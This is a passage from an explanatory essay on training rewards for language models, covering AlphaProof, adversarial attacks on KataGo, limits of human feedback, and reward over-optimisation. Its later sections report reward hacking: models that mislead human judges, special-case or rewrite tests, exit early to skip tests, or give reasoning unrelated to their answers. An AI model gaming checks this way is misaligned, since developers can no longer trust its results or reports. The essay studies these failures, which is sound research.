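| A free simulator | About 19 complete games a second | Running code is cheap, but acting on live websites or in a laboratory is not | Someone has to read the text |
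| A result nobody can fake | The rules decide the winner | Incomplete tests can pass bad code, and lucky guesses can match an answer key | A judge's opinion |
| An equal opponent at every stage | The program's own latest version | Problems don't get harder as the model improves | No obvious equivalent |
| Quick feedback | At most 722 moves to a result, and a search target for every move | Often one mark after thousands of tokens | Good advice may take months to prove itself |

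AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing because it played against an equal opponent, a copy of itself. One side wins every game, even if both play at random, so the program doesn't need pretraining to reach its first success, whereas a language model does. Developers can replace a language model's problems as they become too easy, or have models set problems for themselves, but nothing guarantees that the next problem will be of the right difficulty.

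### AlphaProof, the closest match

Formal mathematics has most of what Go has. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small trusted program checks the whole argument, so a model can't earn a reward for a false step by making it sound convincing. Crouse (2025) notes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that Silver and Sutton date their "era of experience" from AlphaProof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof turns proving a theorem into a one-player game. The position is the list of facts established and goals remaining. A move is a short command called a tactic, which might split a goal in two or apply a known theorem. Each tactic deducts one point, which favours short proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and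 a tree search tries them out in Lean.

Before its main training, AlphaProof's network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs. The main training resembled AlphaZero's, but a proof has no opponent or standard opening position, so the system needed a huge supply of problems. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each formal statement as written.

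For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while solving, by generating variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practising on those. The table gives its results on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
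|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get, and experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

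AlphaProof is also relevant to the claim that reinforcement learning can't exceed the base model. The final version solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search. In the studies by Yue's team, however, the base model caught up with the trained one when given more attempts. AlphaProof's search, its 80 million problems and its much longer training could each explain the difference. The earlier versions might still have caught up with more search than was tested, but AlphaProof's result is better evidence of growing ability than a rise in single-attempt accuracy.

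People still supplied the original problems and the library of mathematical concepts that AlphaProof used. Hubert and colleagues point out that research also involves inventing new concepts, which AlphaProof didn't do. Lean can verify a proof, but it doesn't provide a way to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

### How much one attempt teaches

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the final result of each game and from a target that the search produced for every move. Ordinary RLVR gives a whole answer a single mark. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". He objected that when the answer is right, training also rewards any wrong turns on the way to it.

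Information theory gives a rough measure of the straw. If a model passes with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail mark carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. Self-play keeps a Go program near the maximum, because it wins about half its games.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of new information from each token of text. One bit after a 10,000-token answer is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. If an agent writes a million tokens before its task passes or fails, it gets 3 million times less information per token than in pretraining.

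By this measure, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from very little information. Its 5.3 million answers yielded at most 5.3 million bits of information about correctness, or about 0.7 megabytes. Yet its accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold. Either a model can learn a great deal from that little information, or R1-Zero already had most of what it needed before this training.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information in pretraining concerns things that don't matter for a given task, such as exact wording, while a pass-or-fail mark is entirely about the task. That would explain why reinforcement learning can produce clear gains in as few as ten steps. But according to the essay, these marks carry too little information to teach a model language from scratch, and the method works only when the model is already close to succeeding. AlphaZero-style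 training, by contrast, had to teach the model everything, and took millions of games.

This supports the sceptics' account of where a language model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't establish a ceiling, because even slow learning can add up over a long enough run. Ord notes that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more valuable than others. He expects the low rate of learning to make models' gains narrow, with large improvements at the tasks developers train them on and little elsewhere, much as DeepMind's Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses.

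Karpathy's complaint is about efficiency too. He told Patel that earlier methods were "much worse" because they only imitated people, and that reinforcement learning can find solutions "a human might never come up with". In an earlier post, reported in The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he called reward functions "super sus" but still expected this kind of training to grow substantially.

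Marking each step of an answer would give a language model more feedback than marking only the result, but a person or another model has to do the marking. Karpathy recalled a training run that used a language model as the judge. The scores suddenly became perfect because the answers trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge scored highly. A Go program's search can also exploit errors in its estimates, but not for long, because the program keeps playing games to the end and correcting those estimates against the results.

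### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

Even so, training on real results left Go programs with large blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had also learned by self-play. They trained an attacker only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

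The attacking program was weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The defences helped only against attacks the program had already encountered.

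| Defence | How new attackers did |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training | One won 91% of games with a different trick. Another won 56% with a larger ring against a later version, even when KataGo searched heavily |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo to beat it | One won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's training computing |
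| A different type of neural network | The ring attack still worked |

Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. Nobody can fake a win in Go, but a win only shows that a player can handle what the opponent tried. KataGo is far better than any person at ordinary Go, but it plays worse than an amateur in a few positions that a person can learn to set up.

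These attacks are also relevant to a thought experiment from an online forum, in which a version of AlphaZero is trained only on games against a hired crowd of Go players, from beginners to experts. It would learn to exploit the players' weaknesses, perhaps with strange strategies that none of them would ever have played, rather than copy their moves or take their advice. If the players wanted it to play in a particular style, they would have to lose on purpose whenever it did so, and even that would fail once it was clearly winning. Raters in preference tuning, by contrast, can choose the answer they like.

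In this version people supply the entire reward, but they do so by losing games instead of giving opinions, so their judgement doesn't limit the program. The attacks on KataGo, a real example of training against a fixed opponent, suggest that a program trained this way might beat the people it practised on with moves they would never have found, and still not be good at Go. Hiring players with many different styles would make that less likely.

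### What would test Karpathy's claim

A fair test would change the reward and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train a network to imitate human games, make three copies, and give each the same further training with a different reward:

- a reward model trained on 100,000 human comparisons of positions, as in Karpathy's post
- a reward model trained on the same pairs of positions, with a superhuman Go program choosing the better one
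- wins and losses

If the first copy did worse than the second, the cause would be the raters' misjudgements. If the second did worse than the third, the main cause would be the reward model, which Karpathy thought was the more serious problem. Repeating the test with beginners, club players and professionals as raters would show whether a program can outplay the people who judge it, and by how much. The researchers would also need to run the test with and without search, since search can make up for poor judgement, and to measure the program's strength against outside opponents.

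Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The nearest equivalents are the Atari studies by Christiano's and Ibarz's teams, which trained systems on human comparisons and then measured them by the games' real scores. This worked well in some games and badly in others. The judges only had to spot progress in clips a second or two long. The benefit of a good move in Go may not appear for another hundred moves, so raters could misjudge it much more easily.

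## Whether a ceiling has been proved

Two papers offer mathematical limits on learning from human judgement, but neither shows that preference tuning holds a model to human level. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) argues that human feedback leaves an error that scaling cannot remove, but its main theorem assumes the error floor it is meant to establish. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that a model trained only on rankings can end up far worse than it needed to be, even if the rankings are perfect.

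### Human feedback as a channel

Rodriguez Dominguez describes human feedback as a channel. A task has a true answer or true quality $Y^*$, people turn it into a signal $S$ such as a label or a ranking, and training turns the signal into the model's parameters $\Theta$:

$$Y^* \rightarrow S \rightarrow \Theta.$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing a signal can't add information about its source:

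$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S).$$

If raters give the same mark to a correct proof and to one with a subtle flaw, a model can't learn the difference from their marks, however large it is. The paper attributes the resulting error to raters' random mistakes, their systematic preferences and the detail they lose when they put a judgement into words.

Random mistakes are the weakest of these, because they average out. Picking the right rule out of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits. A yes-or-no label that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, so a few hundred such labels could be enough in principle.

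The inequality also does not account for computation. The rules of Go contain complete information about perfect play, yet a person can write them down without being able to play well. AlphaGo Zero learned to play well from those rules with no other input from people.

### The floor is in the assumptions

The main theorem, which Rodriguez Dominguez calls the Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem, has three assumptions besides some technical conditions:

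1. Everything the model learns about the true answers in training comes through the human signal.
2. With enough data, training finds a model that is the best possible by the human standard.
3. Any model that is best by the human standard falls short of the best by the true standard, by at least some amount $\gamma > 0$.

The theorem concludes that the trained model's error stays at least $\gamma$ above the minimum. In the proof, training finds a model that is best by the human standard, and by the third assumption any such model is at least $\gamma$ worse than the true best. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish whether real human feedback leaves a floor on error, because the third assumption is that it does. The proof never uses the first assumption, which is about information.

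The paper derives similar floors in six mathematical frameworks, and some of them build the gap in the same way. The information-theoretic version is better because it shows that some error must remain if the channel carries fewer bits than the task requires. But the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real task.

A separate theorem covers preference tuning, and it is false as stated. It writes the human score of a policy $\pi$ as its true quality plus a bias:

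$$U_H(\pi) = U^*(\pi) + B(\pi).$$

Contrary to the claim, the policy people score highest can still be the truly best one when the bias varies between policies. For example, if the bias is always half the true quality, it differs between policies of different quality but doesn't change their ranking.

| Policy | True quality | Bias | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
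| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bias varies, but A is best by either measure. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove the general fact behind this example, that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which models a person prefers.

The error is an appeal to symmetry. The proof shows that the bias of the policy people score highest is at least as large as the bias of the truly best policy, then concludes that the reverse also holds. It would hold if the truly best policy also had the highest human score, but the proof hasn't established that. One could repair the theorem by requiring the bias to change which policy ranks first. Some human biases surely do this, but the theorem would then again assume its conclusion.

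### Accuracies below a coin flip

The experiments don't support the argument either. In the main experiments, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on human comparisons of chatbot replies and counted how often each picked the reply people had preferred in 300 new pairs. Every accuracy reported on this data is between 35% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, with or without the extra signal that was supposed to lower the floor.

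The smallest model scored 39.9%. Random guessing would score 40% or less on 300 pairs less than once in a thousand tests. Reversing all the model's choices would have given about 60%, so it had learned something about people's preferences. A mistake such as swapped labels seems a more likely explanation for the low score than a limit on human feedback.

The results don't show a floor. With human labels alone, the largest model's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 45.7% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 16,000, and was still rising at the end. According to the paper, adding the extra signal matched or beat human labels alone at every size, but with 8,000 pairs, human labels alone did slightly better for all three models.

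In another test, the reward model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school maths problem. It did so 69.6% of the time. A score based on the answer key did so 100% of the time, but only because an answer key can't fail at this task. The 69.6% is the accuracy of one reward model, and others might do better. None of the experiments measured how well people do the same tasks.

### An error floor can be above human level

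Rodriguez Dominguez defines a learner as "human-bounded" if its error stays above the lowest achievable error however much data it gets. This definition doesn't depend on human performance, so a system that makes one mistake in a million is human-bounded if a perfect system is possible.

Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly, and the best model that anyone could train would diagnose 98%.

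| Accuracy after training on human feedback | Falls short of the best possible model | Stays at or below human level |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | No | No |
| 90% | Yes, by 8 points | No |
| 75% | Yes, by 23 points | Yes |

The theorems are about the middle column, but the dispute over preference tuning is mostly about the last one. A model with no shortfall can also be worse than the doctors, for example if it is right 75% of the time and no possible model could do better.

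To prove a human-level cap, someone would have to show that the policy people score highest does no better than people do. The generation-verification gap is a reason to doubt such a cap, and training on comparisons can make a model better than the source of the answers being compared. A slide in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describes a model that scored 76.0% on grade-school maths. Training it to imitate a model that scored 75.7% lowered its score to 70.3%. Training it instead with DPO, to prefer that model's answers to those of a model that scored 44.4%, raised its score to 81.5%. Both sources were language models, not people, but both were weaker than the model that learned from them.

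### What rankings leave out

Zhao and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to preference tuning. Their raters never make mistakes, agree with one another and can compare as many answers as the developers want. The only limit is that the raters report which answer is better, but not by how much.

They assume that a pretrained model has a fixed set of skills, which they call circuits, and that tuning changes only which skill it uses for which query. In their example, the model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use the same skill for all three. The numbers below satisfy the example's conditions.

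| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Skill C is the best choice. But preference tuning works like the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. Here the queries are the voters and the skills are the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Skill A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and B gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. A wins because its two narrow wins over C count for more than its one large loss.

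Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose C were worth only 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. All three rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. Any method that uses only rankings gets the same data in both cases, so it can't reliably choose correctly in both.

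The Borda count doesn't always work against a skill like C, because the outcome depends partly on which answers the developers happen to compare. Halpern and colleagues note that the count tends to favour widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that near-duplicates can change the winner. If the comparisons also included two slightly worse versions of C, a first place would earn four points, and C would beat A by 9 points to 8.

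### The square-root bound

The general theorem concerns distortion, a measure from voting theory of how much value a choice loses:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{average value of the best model obtainable from the same base}}{\text{average value of the tuned model}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with $m$ skills and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some task on which the distortion is at least proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. The theorem applies when possible queries far outnumber both the model's skills and the ways it can tell queries apart.

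A small version shows where the square root comes from. Take a model with 100 skills and ten kinds of query that it can't tell apart, each kind with a different favourite skill. Whatever the tuned model does, it must use at least one of those ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that this skill is worth 1 on the tenth of queries that favour it, where the other skills are worth almost nothing, and that on all other queries every skill is worth about 0.01. The rankings can't reveal this. The tuned model's average value is then at most

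$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019,$$

whereas always using the neglected skill would give $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 skills and 100 kinds of query, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

This is a worst case, built by choosing the values after seeing what the training method does. It doesn't estimate the loss on ordinary tasks, and nobody knows how to count a real model's skills. The loss also depends on the model confusing queries that need different skills. In the three-query example, a model that distinguished the third query from the others could use A, A and B for a total of 3, and rankings alone could teach it those choices.

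The bound also assumes that tuning adds no skills, which is the sceptics' disputed view of reinforcement learning. If tuning does add skills, rankings still leave out the size of differences, but the square-root formula may not describe the loss. The theorem doesn't require the skills to be human-level. If all 100 were better than any person's, a badly tuned model could lose most of its potential and still be superhuman.

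### Why backtracking might lose

Zhao and colleagues think their result helps explain why preference tuning has improved reasoning less than instruction-following and safety. Backtracking, in which a model rechecks its steps and sometimes starts again, lengthens answers to easy questions without improving them, but it can correct the answer to a hard one. Models are poor at detecting when backtracking is needed, and in DeepSeek R1's answers the vast majority of it served no purpose. Backtracking therefore resembles skill C, which is slightly worse on most queries and much better on a few.

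To test whether raters would penalise backtracking, the researchers took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs, both when given InstructGPT's rating instructions and when simply asked which answer was better.

The test involved no people, and both answers were always correct, so it left out the cases where backtracking improves accuracy. Including them might not change the result. Suppose direct answers are right 60% of the time and backtracking ones 90%, independently of each other. Raters always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, choose the direct answer when both are right, and split evenly when both are wrong. Direct answers then win 62% of comparisons, although a reward for correct answers would clearly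 favour backtracking. On harder questions, where direct answers are right only 40% of the time and backtracking ones still 90%, backtracking wins 57%. So preference tuning could encourage backtracking if the questions were hard enough, or if developers hid the working from raters.

### When choices reveal more than a ranking

Real raters are inconsistent, and this can help show how much better one answer is than another, which a single ranking leaves out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose an answer that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.1 units only 52% of the time. With enough comparisons, the size of the difference could be calculated from how often people choose each answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that there is then no distortion, provided every comparison reflects the same set of values.

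Real choices probably don't follow this pattern closely. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore treats these improvements as equally large. Zhao and colleagues also prove a distortion bound for a variant in which choices depend on the ratio of two values. In that variant, people choose the higher-valued option 80% of the time whether the values are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.08 and 0.02, so it's impossible to tell from the choices which query matters more. However, *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, reports that a reward model can learn a significant amount about strength from choices alone.

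Disagreement between people causes a further loss. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by a number $s$. The larger $s$ is, the more consistently people choose. At $s = 5$, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. Suppose 20% of people have these values, and the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The comparisons then split almost exactly 50–50, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though A's average value is 0.2 and B's is 0.08.

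If each person makes one comparison, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. A method called Nash learning achieves this limit. It skips the reward model and looks for the policy whose answers hold up best in comparisons against any rival policy. Standard preference tuning does worse, and its worst case can grow exponentially with $s$ when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of user, anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal which answers have the highest average value.

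### Scores and independent checks

These limits apply to rankings. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of numerical scores can keep the distortion below a fixed level. The number needed grows with the square of the logarithm of $m$, so going from 100 skills to 10,000 only quadruples it. They also suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one answer is much better. In the three-query example, A and C would then tie on the first two queries and C would win the third.

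Whitfill and Slocum tried numerical scores in practice by asking labellers, for more than 25,000 pairs of replies, how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. This took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts picked the preferred reply in new pairs about as often as one trained on the choices alone (51.6% against 51.1%). When they weighted each pair by the amount offered, the model trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on style, as the theory would predict, because knowing the size of each preference helps a model get the important cases right at the expense of minor ones.

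Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to get information, including asking each person for two comparisons, asking for the best of three answers, and recording how long people take to decide. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded labels, which record how strong a preference is, beat other methods by 2–5% on average.

None of this helps when raters can't see an answer's merit, because they will give it a low score just as they would rank it last. Rewarding such an answer takes a signal from another source, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Rodriguez Dominguez also points out that a signal with information the human labels lack can reduce the remaining error, and a signal that fully determines the true answer can remove it. This point doesn't depend on the faulty theorem.

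## How far a reward can be optimised before it is gamed

A proof checker or a test suite can reward a good answer that human raters wouldn't recognise as good, but only if its verdicts stay accurate while a model trains hard to pass. The case for outcome rewards depends on that accuracy. Karpathy's case against preference tuning depends on reward models losing accuracy under the same pressure, because he expected a policy to find answers that score well for no good reason. Over-optimisation means training so hard against an imperfect reward that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers have measured it carefully for reward models. The evidence about automatic checks is more scattered, but models clearly game those too.

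### How true quality rises and then falls

Plotting true quality against the amount of training takes thousands of measurements, and asking people for each one would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold scores of the policy's answers.

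They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. For best-of-n, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The number $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The researchers fitted both to the data separately for each method. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

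This example uses best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled answers, so each distance corresponds to a value of $n$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
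| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

With these values, picking the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the highest-scoring of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The earlier best-of-n arithmetic had no such peak because it treated the judge's errors as random noise. Gao and colleagues show that such noise slows the gains but can't reverse them. They attribute the fall mostly to the policy's answers drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length has stopped helping.

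Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so training could go further before quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Developers use a KL penalty to prevent this problem, but policies trained with it were no better than policies trained without it at the same distance from the starting model. The penalty only made them stop sooner, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

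Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality.

In all of Gao's experiments, the labels agreed perfectly with the assumed truth. The curves therefore measure only the reward model's failure to reproduce its judge's preferences, which is the second of Karpathy's two problems, and not the judge's own mistakes.

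### What more comparisons buy

Gao's team found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the policy stops before it has used what the comparisons can teach. If $K$ is much larger, the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors.

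The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best $n$ for each, up to 8,192. The peaks closely followed the square root of $\log M$ at all three model sizes, and the pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, and the same improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Using $\log M$ instead, which fits the smallest reward model almost as well, lowers that figure to 150 million. Both figures are far more than developers could collect from people.

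The theorem behind the formula assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, which makes the theorem a weaker limit than it looks and the experiments better evidence. But the experiments tested only best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, with no people and no actual training of a policy. All the comparisons were also between the starting model's answers, so the results don't cover developers who keep collecting new comparisons.

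DeepSeek's training of R1 suggests that this limit matters in practice. In the last round, the company used reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward gaming.

### Wrong answers that people accept

A policy that exploits a reward model may produce obvious nonsense, which developers can spot. It would be worse if the policy learned to exploit weaknesses that the reward model shares with people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose true answers they knew.

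In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned two versions of this model, one with a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and the other with a general reward model trained on people's choices between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a model wrote code for a competition-style problem.

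Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task. Ten students who had used Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning.

| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
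|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the specialised reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after tuning, so they weren't being lazy. The tuned model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

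In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that the training set-up explained much of the result. They report that the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, when the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer.

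They repeated the training with a newer model that could take in the whole passage, gave the reward model the passage too, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. Cutting the passage again removed most of that improvement, but accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people, the training with the specialised reward model or the programming experiment, where they found less severe truncation affecting roughly a third of the problems. Their results leave intact the finding that the original tuned models misled people, but show that preference tuning can make a model more accurate when the judge has the information needed to tell right from wrong. A judge without that information can only reward how convincing the argument sounds. The judge lacked it in this experiment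 because of an error, but raters who couldn't follow a model's work would normally lack it too.

### Gaming an automatic check

The programming half of the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues is also evidence about automatic checks, because it used no reward model. A pilot study had shown that people judge programs by writing a few simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including ones the students wrote later that were never used in training. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untuned model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

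Leading developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes returned the exact values needed to pass a test instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests themselves. The next month, OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to end programs early so that the tests never ran. Later that year, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings.

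When these checks pass wrong answers, the errors matter especially for the hope of exceeding human ability. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes one attempt in 1,000, however hard the problem is. If training makes every passing answer more common by the same factor, genuine solutions will make up a smaller share of the model's passing answers on problems it rarely solved before training.

| Genuine success rate before training | Share of passing answers that are genuine |
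|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

A small gap in the tests does almost no harm on problems the model can often solve. On the hardest problems, where a new ability would have to appear, most of what training reinforces could be cheating. Real training may do better than this if a genuine method carries over between problems and each cheat works on only one, or worse if one cheat works everywhere.

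A correct answer can also come with reasoning that had nothing to do with it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. For the first, they cut off a model's reasoning after each token, made it answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is

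$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning, $p_k$ is the answer's probability after $k$ tokens, and JS is a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. For the second measure, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out from what remained, with and without the original question. If the question made no difference, the reasoning was sufficient on its own.

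In one study, a small Qwen model was trained with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the 40 the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning, and on 17 the reasoning became less sufficient for reaching the answer. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

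This is a milder failure than special-casing a test, because the answers were right and a model that can solve a puzzle directly gains little from written steps. The models were also small and the puzzles often didn't need reasoning, so the result may not hold for harder problems. But a developer who reads the reasoning to learn how a model got its answer could be misled. Yu and colleagues found that first training on a few good worked examples raised both scores, as did rewarding the two properties directly, with no loss of accuracy.

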